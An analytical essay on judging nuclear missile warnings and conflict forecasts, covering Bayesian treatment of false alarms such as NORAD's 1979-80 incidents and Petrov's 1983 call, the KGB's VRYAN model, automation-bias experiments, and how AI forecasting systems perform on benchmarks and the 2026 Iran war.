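A leader warned of a missile attack may have only minutes to assess the warning and respond, whereas American officials in September 1962 had weeks to argue about what the Soviet Union might be doing in Cuba. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the outside advisers on the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimates that Soviet leaders of the early 1980s would usually have had no more than ten minutes to respond after confirming an attack. A leader who receives such a warning has to determine what is happening now, specifically whether missiles are in the air.

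Suppose that a warning system gives one false alarm a year and detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it sounds an alarm today. The probability of an attack is not 99 per cent, because it also depends on the base rate, which is how likely an attack was before the alarm. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

The rule is easiest to apply by counting days. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, a million such days will contain, on average, one attack, which the system has a 99 per cent chance of detecting, and about 2,740 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore 0.99/2,741, or about 0.04 per cent. If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in a thousand, a million such days will contain, on average, 1,000 attacks, of which the system will detect 990, and about 2,737 false alarms.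 The probability that an alarm is real rises to 990/3,727, or about 27 per cent.

The sensor has not changed. Engineers can estimate its false-alarm rate by running it for years, but the one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack is a political judgement about another government. Kennedy's lower estimate of the chance of war in October 1962 was one in three, which comes to about 3 per cent a day over 13 days. If he had meant the chance of a surprise Soviet attack, rather than war of any kind, an alarm from this system would have had about a 92 per cent chance of being real. The false report of a missile flying towards Florida came on the last of those 13 days.

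### What a second sensor adds

A second sensor with the same error rates can help a great deal if the two sensors make their mistakes independently. The table gives the probability of an attack after the first sensor has sounded an alarm.

| Second sensor | Base rate one in a million | Base rate one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 27% |
| Agrees, errors independent | 12% | 99% |
| Agrees, one false alarm in ten has a shared cause | 0.35% | 78% |
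| Agrees, all errors shared | 0.04% | 27% |
| Silent, errors independent | under 0.001% | 0.4% |

If two independent sensors each give one false alarm a year, both will give one on the same day about once in 365 years. If one in ten of those false alarms comes from a fault that affects both sensors, they will give false alarms together about once in ten years. When only one sensor reports an attack, the lack of an alarm from the other is strong evidence against it, as long as the second sensor is working and could have detected the missiles by then.

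The probability of attack that justifies launching depends on how much harm waiting would do. Suppose that launching because of a false alarm does 1,000 units of harm, and that waiting during a real attack does 20 units more harm than launching, because the missiles in silos are lost but the submarines survive. Launching is then the better choice only if the probability of an attack is above 98 per cent. If waiting would do 500 units more harm, because the attack would destroy nearly everything, the threshold falls to 67 per cent. A government with secure submarines can therefore require stronger evidence of an attack before it launches.

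### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, had several false alarms within a year. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the display had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack. The display also appeared at several command centres, so it did not look like a local fault.

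The pattern was convincing because it came from software that simulated a Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was using the software to test its computers, and it had somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. A memorandum to President Carter explains that the system automatically passed such warnings to other command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Their agreement was not independent evidence, because they were all seeing the output of one computer. The useful evidence came from the satellites and radars themselves, which showed no missiles.

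On 3 June 1980 a NORAD computer sent messages that should have reported 000 missiles, but some of the zeros had turned into 2s. The messages reported 2 missiles launched from submarines, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The satellites and radars showed nothing, and commanders called off further action. NORAD kept the computer running to find the fault, and on 6 June it produced another false alarm. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

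During one of these alarms, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before he planned to wake Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 resembles the stray 2s of the June alarm, but the original account also mentions an exercise tape, which fits November better.

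Checking the original sensor data does not help if the sensor itself is wrong. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon misidentified an object from space as a missile launched from a submarine. An officer checking that radar's data would have seen the same false reading, so a different kind of sensor was needed to correct it.

In a memo quoted by Time, Brown told Carter that the automated parts of the system might occasionally give misleading warnings, but that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed, arguing that these alarms could have ended much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Bayes' rule supports his point about political tension. None of these alarms came during a nuclear crisis, so they are weak evidence of what the same officers would have done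 if an attack had seemed plausible.

Frequent false alarms would probably also lead officers to doubt the alarm that came with a real attack. If the system in the first example gave a false alarm every week, there would be only a 0.7 per cent chance that an alarm during the crisis meant an attack, and officers would be right to doubt it.

### Five missiles in September 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. He made this judgment even though the political situation gave him reason to believe the warning. Relations with Washington were very bad, and earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down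 a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the false alarm.

Suppose one real first strike in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, and half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing five missiles then divides the odds of an attack by 50, which reduces the probability in the crisis example from 27 per cent to 0.7 per cent. If instead one first strike in five would begin this way, perhaps with a few missiles aimed at command posts, the probability falls only to 13 per cent. Petrov's argument was therefore good only if he understood how the Americans would attack, which he could not learn from the satellites.

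The Soviet ground radars had not detected any missiles either, but at first this was very weak evidence against an attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board estimates that the satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from American territory and the radars about 13, so the radars would have detected nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack.

### VRYAN

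The Soviet Union also used a computer model to judge how likely an American attack was in the first place. The KGB, its main intelligence service, developed VRYAN (from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack") in the 1970s and put it into operation in 1979. The advisory board's review, declassified in 2015, describes a database of 40,000 weighted items on military, political and economic strength, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves.

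The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60, and would have preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. At 40 the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior, and below that the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the missing words make it unclear who expected this. The board found no evidence that the Politburo, the group of top party leaders, had made plans based on the score.

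VRYAN may have measured the balance of power fairly well. American simulations from the time of the review suggested that Soviet forces were highly vulnerable to a surprise attack. But the KGB interpreted VRYAN's score on the weak premise that an American government with a decisive advantage might use it to attack. The United States had a much bigger nuclear lead in the 1950s and did not attack, which should have counted against this premise. Adding more items to the score could not correct the premise, because the KGB relied on it to interpret the whole score.

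The exact threshold also made the model look more precise than it was. If the model overestimated American power by one eighth, a true score of 45 would appear as 40. The board suspects that Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers, found a number like this persuasive, but it admits that VRYAN's influence on the Politburo is unclear.

The evidence that the KGB reinforced its own fear is stronger for an intelligence-gathering campaign that was also called VRYAN. In 1981 the KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, declared that the new American government was preparing for war, and ordered his officers abroad to look for signs of it. Their instructions covered NATO's war plans and the movement of gold, expensive jewellery and rare paintings. From February 1983 KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. None of the political officers working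 on VRYAN in London believed that an attack was imminent, but the station sent alarming reports anyway to satisfy Moscow. The CIA (1997) adds that the KGB abandoned its usual caution in collecting such signs, and that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced Soviet fears.

Suppose ten stations each send an alarming report, and Moscow thinks each report is twice as likely if an attack is coming. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and turn a one-in-a-thousand chance into a roughly even one. If the stations would have sent the same reports whether or not an attack was coming, because Moscow had demanded them, they shouldn't change the odds. The review does not say how much such reports affected the computer's score.

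American analysts also had to judge whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack. In November 1983, during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that practised the release of nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 nevertheless concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later said it thought the fear was genuine and the estimates were far too confident. The National Security Archive (2015) agrees that the fear was real, but reports fierce disagreement among policymakers and historians.

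The board wanted analysts to give two figures for each plausible explanation: its probability and the harm that would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. If toning down an exercise does 1 unit of harm and alarming a frightened opponent does 50, toning it down is worthwhile when the chance that the fear is genuine is above 2 per cent. An AI adviser could easily present its advice this way, and an official could see which figure to dispute.

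### How far people defer to a machine

Brown's human safeguards work only if people are willing to disagree with a computer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a system's advice when there is good reason to accept it.

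Errors by automated systems and errors by their operators can both kill people. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, partly because of faults in automated tracking and identification. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

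*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested deference to advice among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they had ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at each aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly decided whether its advice was right.

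People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

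In a 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. The totals used to calculate these percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. A statistical model that adjusts for differences such as practice scores predicts that, when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent.

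Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and treat this as algorithm aversion. The figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadets' 516 trials are about as many as all their easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 is 524). If all those rounds were counted, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would be recorded as having rejected the advice.

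Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it couldn't help here because the researchers made the advice equally unreliable in both cases. The study can't show that military education caused the difference between the groups, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right compared with the public's 52.

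Neither experiment put anyone in a situation much like a nuclear alarm. But if an officer accepted 8.3 per cent of false alarms and the system produced one a year, the officer would accept one about every 12 years. Requiring a second officer to agree would extend this interval to about 145 years if their mistakes were independent. The interval would grow much less if both officers had the same training and were looking at the same screen.

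### Whether AI would make warnings more reliable

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the case for using AI in early warning, which is that AI can process huge amounts of data quickly and so might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. In June 1980, a program could have found within seconds that no satellite or radar had detected the missiles on the warning displays, though this would not have needed AI. A language model might be more useful for checking whether two reports share a source, or whether a radar that has detected nothing could have seen the missiles yet. More trust in the ship's computer might have saved everyone on the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down.

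Pessimists reply that automation would make nuclear systems more dangerous. One reason, which Horowitz raised, is that a detection system would have to train largely on simulated attacks. The false alarm of November 1979 came from a simulated attack, which a system trained this way might have classified as real with high confidence.

A more reliable system would also make each remaining false alarm more persuasive. If AI cut false alarms to one in ten years, the probability that an alarm in the crisis example meant a real attack would rise from 27 to 78 per cent. That would be above the 67 per cent threshold for a government whose forces could not survive an attack. Believing the alarm would be reasonable if the system were that reliable, but a leader who wrongly believed the developers' claim about its reliability could launch because of a false alarm.

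To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms come less than once in ten years, a government would need to run a warning system for 30 years without one, and any major software update could make the earlier record misleading. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, worry that leaders would come to trust a system during quiet years, even though those years provide almost no evidence that it could recognise an attack. They also conclude from VRYAN that biased instructions about what data to collect could make an AI system reinforce its users' existing fears.

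People may also check an accurate system less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which participants over-relied more often on consistently accurate automation than on automation whose accuracy varied. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting deliberate errors in an AI system's output to see whether operators notice. In its military example, operators must catch mistaken threat warnings by comparing them with other data. If many operators miss the same errors, commanders might introduce a checklist.

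These drills seem worth trying, but if every planted error were a false alarm, operators could learn to dismiss alarms. The drills would also need to include simulated attacks, some that the AI misses and some that it correctly reports. They should run on equipment disconnected from the live warning system, because NORAD's test software caused the alarm of November 1979.

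## Forecasting conflict between states

A forecaster has to estimate how likely an attack was before an alarm sounded, because no sensor can measure that probability. A probabilistic forecast gives the chance that a precisely described event will happen by a certain date, for example a 20 per cent chance that Indian and Pakistani troops will exchange artillery fire before 1 April. "Tensions will remain high" is not a forecast in this sense, because almost no event could prove it wrong.

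Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which for a single question is

(p − y)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent earns 0.25. The table scores two invented forecasters on the same four questions.

| Event by June | Happened? | A's forecast | A's score | B's forecast | B's score |
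|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border clash | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Ceasefire | No | 20% | 0.04 | 25% | 0.06 |
| New sanctions | No | 70% | 0.49 | 25% | 0.06 |
| Ambassador expelled | No | 10% | 0.01 | 25% | 0.06 |
| Average | | | 0.14 | | 0.19 |

B is perfectly calibrated, since one in four of the events happened, but B's forecasts don't help identify which one. A made a bad mistake about sanctions and still has the better score. Four questions are far too few to judge A's calibration, which would take dozens of forecasts at each probability level.

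The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by exaggerating to 100 per cent.

### From news reports to a probability

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that takes them through a series of steps. The company Cassi AI has one of the best. Its system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out anything irrelevant or out of date, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final figure. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, describes a winning bot from 2025 that wrote an "outside view" report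 and an "inside view" report before making five predictions with a mixture of models. Forecasters usually use "outside view" to mean how often such events happen and "inside view" to mean what is special about the present case.

In a hypothetical border dispute, troops have clashed in 6 of the last 40 quarters, so the base rate is 15 per cent. The system then finds reports that one side has moved artillery forward, which happened before half of the clashes but in only a tenth of the quiet quarters. This evidence multiplies the odds of a clash by five, from 15:85 to 75:85, and raises the probability to 47 per cent. Five runs of the system might give 35, 42, 47, 52 and 60 per cent, which average 47.

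The averaged forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average score of the runs, and it is usually better. If the event happens, forecasts of 30 and 70 per cent score 0.49 and 0.09, an average of 0.29, while a single forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. But all the runs may share a bad base rate. If 4 of those 6 clashes came in the last 8 quarters, a system that looked only at those two years would start from 50 per cent and end at 83 per cent.

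Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues that AI forecasters' great advantage is the amount of research they can do. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. It can therefore work out base rates where a person would have to guess. The article also reports that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident, and that they sometimes misapply probability and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

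### Where machines stand in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments. In 2024 the best language models did about as well as the public and clearly worse than superforecasters. By July 2026 systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

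The benchmark has two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from series such as share prices and counts of conflict events. In early results, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions. Market questions come from prediction platforms and more often require judgement about a single new event. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the median superforecaster on these too.

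Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

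Dominus, a pseudonymous writer, points out in *The Copier Line* (2026) that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for market questions. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than that price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A system could therefore do very well on these questions by copying the market, but copying would not help in a crisis that no market covers.

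Metaculus avoids the first problem by having ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of leading bots by 20 points per question. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), which could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. Combining the forecasts of all 274 bots produced a much worse result than combining those of the best ten, so adding forecasts doesn't help if they are poor.

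On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winner, which beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the competition covered only four months. Its questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak.

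These results provide little evidence about forecasting war in particular. ForecastBench reports separate headline scores for dataset and market questions, but not for geopolitics. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that some market questions concern new geopolitical situations, while others ask for a casualty count or a commodity price on a given date. A system could be excellent at the second kind and mediocre at the first, and its overall score would not show the difference.

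### When the model already knows the answer

Forecasting tournaments are slow because everyone has to wait for the outcomes. Testing a model on past events is much quicker, but the model may have read about the outcome during training, a problem researchers call leakage. For example, a model could correctly predict that Khrushchev will withdraw his missiles from Cuba just by recalling the history.

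Some researchers have tried to stop models from using answers they saw in training by telling them to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023, then compared how well they did on questions whose answers they could have seen in training and on later ones whose answers they couldn't. The instruction removed only 48 per cent of the difference. It removed 91 per cent for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because wars and elections get so much newspaper coverage.

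Human forecasters found the two sets of questions about equally difficult, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so the later questions were probably not much harder. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before the end of DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but after the end of GPT-5.1's, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that were new to both, so general forecasting skill doesn't explain its better score on the 2024 questions.

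Instructing a model to ignore events after a certain date fails because it changes what the model writes without removing what it learned. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100 per cent and mentioned that Turkey and Hungary had ratified the new membership, which happened after its cutoff date. Most leakage was harder to see. About 98 per cent of the models' written explanations contained no forbidden information, yet their forecasts were still more accurate than they should have been without it. Models trained to reason at length wrote slightly cleaner explanations, but the excess accuracy of their forecasts was larger. The absence of forbidden information in a model's explanation is therefore very weak evidence that the model didn't use any.

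*AI forecasting in 2026* gives leakage as a reason to distrust papers that claim machines have matched superforecasters on past questions. ForecastBench uses only questions about events that haven't happened yet, which rules out leakage, as Epoch AI notes.

### Forecasting the 2026 war with Iran

Testing models on a war that began after their training data ends is another way to avoid the problem. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five models on the American and Israeli attack on Iran of 28 February 2026 and the first week of the war. At each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, the models received a large collection of earlier news reports and three to five questions, 42 in all. Each model answered every question once, giving its reasoning and a probability.

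The researchers scored the answers by subtracting the average error from 1, so a perfect forecaster would get 1 and someone who always said 50 per cent would get 0.5. The models averaged 0.72, ranging from 0.63 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Gemini 3.1 Flash and a Qwen model.

| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Will energy importers look for other suppliers? | 0.91 |
| Could nuclear weapons be used? | 0.91 |
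| Will Iran retaliate for the first strikes? | 0.88 |
| Will the United States strike Iran? | 0.81 |
| Could Iran begin to pursue a ceasefire or talks? | 0.55 |
| Could the United States deploy ground forces? | 0.38 |
| Could international navies escort merchant ships? | 0.34 |
| Will Iran withdraw from non-proliferation commitments? | 0.18 |

The models did best on questions about energy and markets, with an average of 0.79. They did worst on political signals and on the spread of the war to new countries and weapons, with an average of 0.67 on each. One would expect this if they were better at tracing the effects of a closed gas plant than at judging what a government intends. On Iran's non-proliferation commitments, they gave an average probability of 82 per cent to an outcome that didn't happen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that a formal withdrawal was unlikely, but its score implies that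 it gave the outcome a probability of 66 per cent. It may have counted lesser steps as withdrawal, which the wording of the question allowed.

Some of the forecasts were also hard to reconcile. On 27 February Gemini gave a 75 per cent chance that the United States would strike Iran, and a 65 per cent chance that it would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. A government could do one and then the other, but an official who asked only one of these questions would have been misled.

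The overall scores are hard to interpret. Unlike the Brier score, this measure rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening can expect to score 0.58 by reporting 70 per cent and 0.70 by reporting 100 per cent. The study also did not compare the models with human forecasters or a simple rule. If three quarters of the events happened, answering 100 per cent to every question would have scored 0.75, the same as the best models. All 42 questions concern one war, so a model that expected escalation, for whatever reason, would have been right on many of them.

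Later information also seems to have leaked in through the news reports, not the training data. When the researchers asked on 28 February whether Iran would retaliate, Claude mentioned Iranian missile strikes that had already happened and named Mojtaba Khamenei as the new supreme leader, an event the study's own timeline puts on 3 March. Claude put the probability of retaliation at 95 per cent, the highest of the five models. News sites often update an article without changing its original date, which may explain the leak. The other models' published answers to that question contain no such information, so the leak doesn't discredit the whole study, but it shows how difficult it is to reconstruct what anyone could have known on a given day.

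The nuclear question is the most relevant one here. The scores imply that the models put the chance of nuclear use between 3 and 15 per cent. They scored well because no nuclear weapons were used, but an official would react very differently to a 3 per cent risk than to a 15 per cent risk, and we can't tell from one war which estimate was more accurate.

### Forecasting with conflict statistics

Political scientists also forecast conflict with statistical models that don't use language models. The best-known public system is VIEWS, from researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Every month it estimates how many people will die in each country in fighting that involves a government, up to three years ahead. Its models are trained on records of past violence and data on factors such as population, wealth and political institutions.

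VIEWS also runs prediction competitions. In the first, teams forecast changes in violence in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. In the 2023/24 challenge, teams had to give probabilities for a range of possible death tolls. These probabilities suit war better than a single number, since a conflict that will probably kill 50 people next month may have a small chance of killing 5,000. The main score works like adding up the Brier scores for yes-or-no forecasts at every possible threshold, such as whether more than 10 or more than 100 people will die.

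One benchmark for the teams' models reused each country's death tolls from the previous 12 months. A rule like this does surprisingly well because most wars continue and most peaceful countries stay peaceful. Suppose that 30 of 200 countries are at war, and that over the next year three of those wars end and two new ones begin. Predicting no change is right for 195 countries, or 97.5 per cent, but it misses both new wars. Statistical models are more sophisticated but also rely heavily on recent violence, so they are good at forecasting wars already under way and much weaker at forecasting outbreaks. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call outbreaks in previously peaceful countries the hard problem of conflict prediction. They tried to predict these outbreaks better by using the topics in more than four million newspaper articles.

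War between states is even harder to forecast, because most of the data comes from civil wars. The Correlates of War project, a standard historical source, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, or about one every two years. Around 190 states make nearly 18,000 pairs, so at that rate a randomly chosen pair has roughly a 1 in 36,000 chance of starting a war in a given year. The actual risk is far below this average for Fiji and Paraguay and far above it for India and Pakistan.

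Language models may help forecast outbreaks of war because they can read reports that an army is gathering at a border. The day before the attack on Iran, five models put the chance of an American strike at between 75 and 90 per cent, but newspapers were already reporting widely on an enormous American military build-up. To find out whether the models can recognise a coming war, researchers would also need to test them on build-ups that ended peacefully.

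### One in a thousand or one in a hundred

One forecaster puts the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in war at 0.1 per cent a year, and another puts it at 1 per cent. Over 50 years, the first figure implies a chance of about 5 per cent and the second nearly 40 per cent, so a government should care a great deal about which is right.

The record can hardly tell them apart. Each year without nuclear use is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, times as likely if the first forecaster is right. For the record to favour the first by 20 to 1, the number of quiet years has to be

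ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331

The 81 years without nuclear use since 1945 favour a forecaster who puts the annual risk at 0.1% over one who puts it at 1%, but only by about 2 to 1. If a state used a nuclear weapon next year, that event would favour the second forecaster by 10 to 1, and the full record would then favour the second by about 5 to 1. These ratios assume that the risk is the same every year, but it was clearly higher in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, than in 1995.

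Scoring the forecasts doesn't help much either. If the true risk is 1 per cent, the first forecaster's expected Brier score is only 0.00008 worse than the second's. The difference between DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 on the leaked questions was more than 800 times as large. A tournament that ranks forecasters by average score gives them almost no reason to care whether a small probability should be ten times smaller.

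Good forecasters still deserve some trust because the same habits, such as starting from a base rate and updating by the right amount, work on many subjects. Researchers can also test small probabilities without waiting for centuries. Suppose a system gives 0.1 per cent to each of 331 unrelated events, such as particular coups and bank failures, and a rival gives each of them 1 per cent. If none happens within the year, that result was about 20 times as likely under the system's forecasts as under the rival's. AI makes such tests practical, since few people would be willing to research 331 events that almost certainly won't happen. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments could add such questions and report them separately.

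Forecasters can also get more out of the record by breaking the question into parts. Suppose that nuclear-armed states have a serious crisis once every five years, that one crisis in ten becomes a war, and that one such war in twenty turns nuclear. The annual risk is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent. If half of such wars turn nuclear, it is 1 per cent. Forecasters can build up a record on crises fairly quickly, and there is a little historical evidence on the last step. The Soviet Union and China fought in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999, without using nuclear weapons. That result is 3.6 times as likely if one such war in twenty turns nuclear as it is if half do. This is stronger evidence for the lower annual risk than 81 years without nuclear war provide.

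Sceptics can fairly answer that skill on ordinary questions is least likely to help with the last step. Both of those wars were limited, and neither side was close to losing its army or its government, so they are weak evidence about a war that one side is losing badly. Simulated leaders have tended to use nuclear weapons in that situation. Two forecasters could therefore have identical records on crises and border clashes and still give probabilities of nuclear use that differ tenfold.

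In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The median nuclear expert put the chance of human extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.074 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their near-term accuracy gives no reason to prefer either figure.

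Base rates can also fail when the world changes quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, although their methods work well elsewhere. A base rate for nuclear use drawn mostly from the Cold War could be too high or too low for a world with nine nuclear-armed states and new kinds of weapons.

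A government in a crisis would also want to know how its own actions would change the risk. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead an adviser. War may be more likely in years when the United States sends aircraft carriers to a region, but governments send carriers when they already expect trouble, so this doesn't show that the carriers make war more likely. The institute is studying how well AI distinguishes correlation from causation in Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

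## Why strategic judgement is harder to test than physical science

Researchers can reload a saved game of Freeciv as often as they like, but nobody can rerun October 1962 with a different decision. This is one of several ways in which strategy differs from the subjects where AI systems have improved fastest. A system can become reliable at some kind of work, and people can confirm that it has, when five conditions hold:

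1. Similar cases come up again and again.
2. The regularities behind them stay the same.
3. People can measure the state of the world.
4. Predictions do not change what they predict.
5. People agree on what counts as success.

Nuclear strategy falls short on all five, to different degrees. If that is right, a model's scores in physics and mathematics are weak evidence of the quality of its strategic advice.

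The conditions matter for training as well as testing. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra et al., 2026), a survey of reasoning models in 28 disciplines, describes RetroDFM-R, which works out how to make a molecule from simpler ones. Its developers trained it by rewarding answers that passed a chemical check, but nobody could write such a check for strategic advice to a president such as Kennedy.

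### Cases that recur

A meteorologist can check a forecast of rain in Paris the next day, but a strategist can't check a theory of how nuclear wars begin against a real case, because two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war.

Cosmologists can test their theories more easily than nuclear strategists can, even though they have only one universe and can't experiment on it. The universe contains billions of galaxies, so a theory of its history makes many separate predictions that telescopes can check. In 1948 physicists predicted that faint radiation should be left over from the early universe, and radio astronomers found it by accident in the 1960s. Laboratory experiments on Earth also test the same physics of atoms and light, but no experiment can put a government in fear of annihilation.

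Nuclear strategy does have related cases on which forecasts can be tested. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, compares forecasts of civil war that researchers made in 2011 with what happened up to 2018. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, and better for major conflicts than for minor ones. This is good evidence that a forecasting method can be reliable for armed conflict in general. It is weaker evidence about nuclear war, because the governments in those wars weren't deciding whether to risk a nuclear attack on their own cities.

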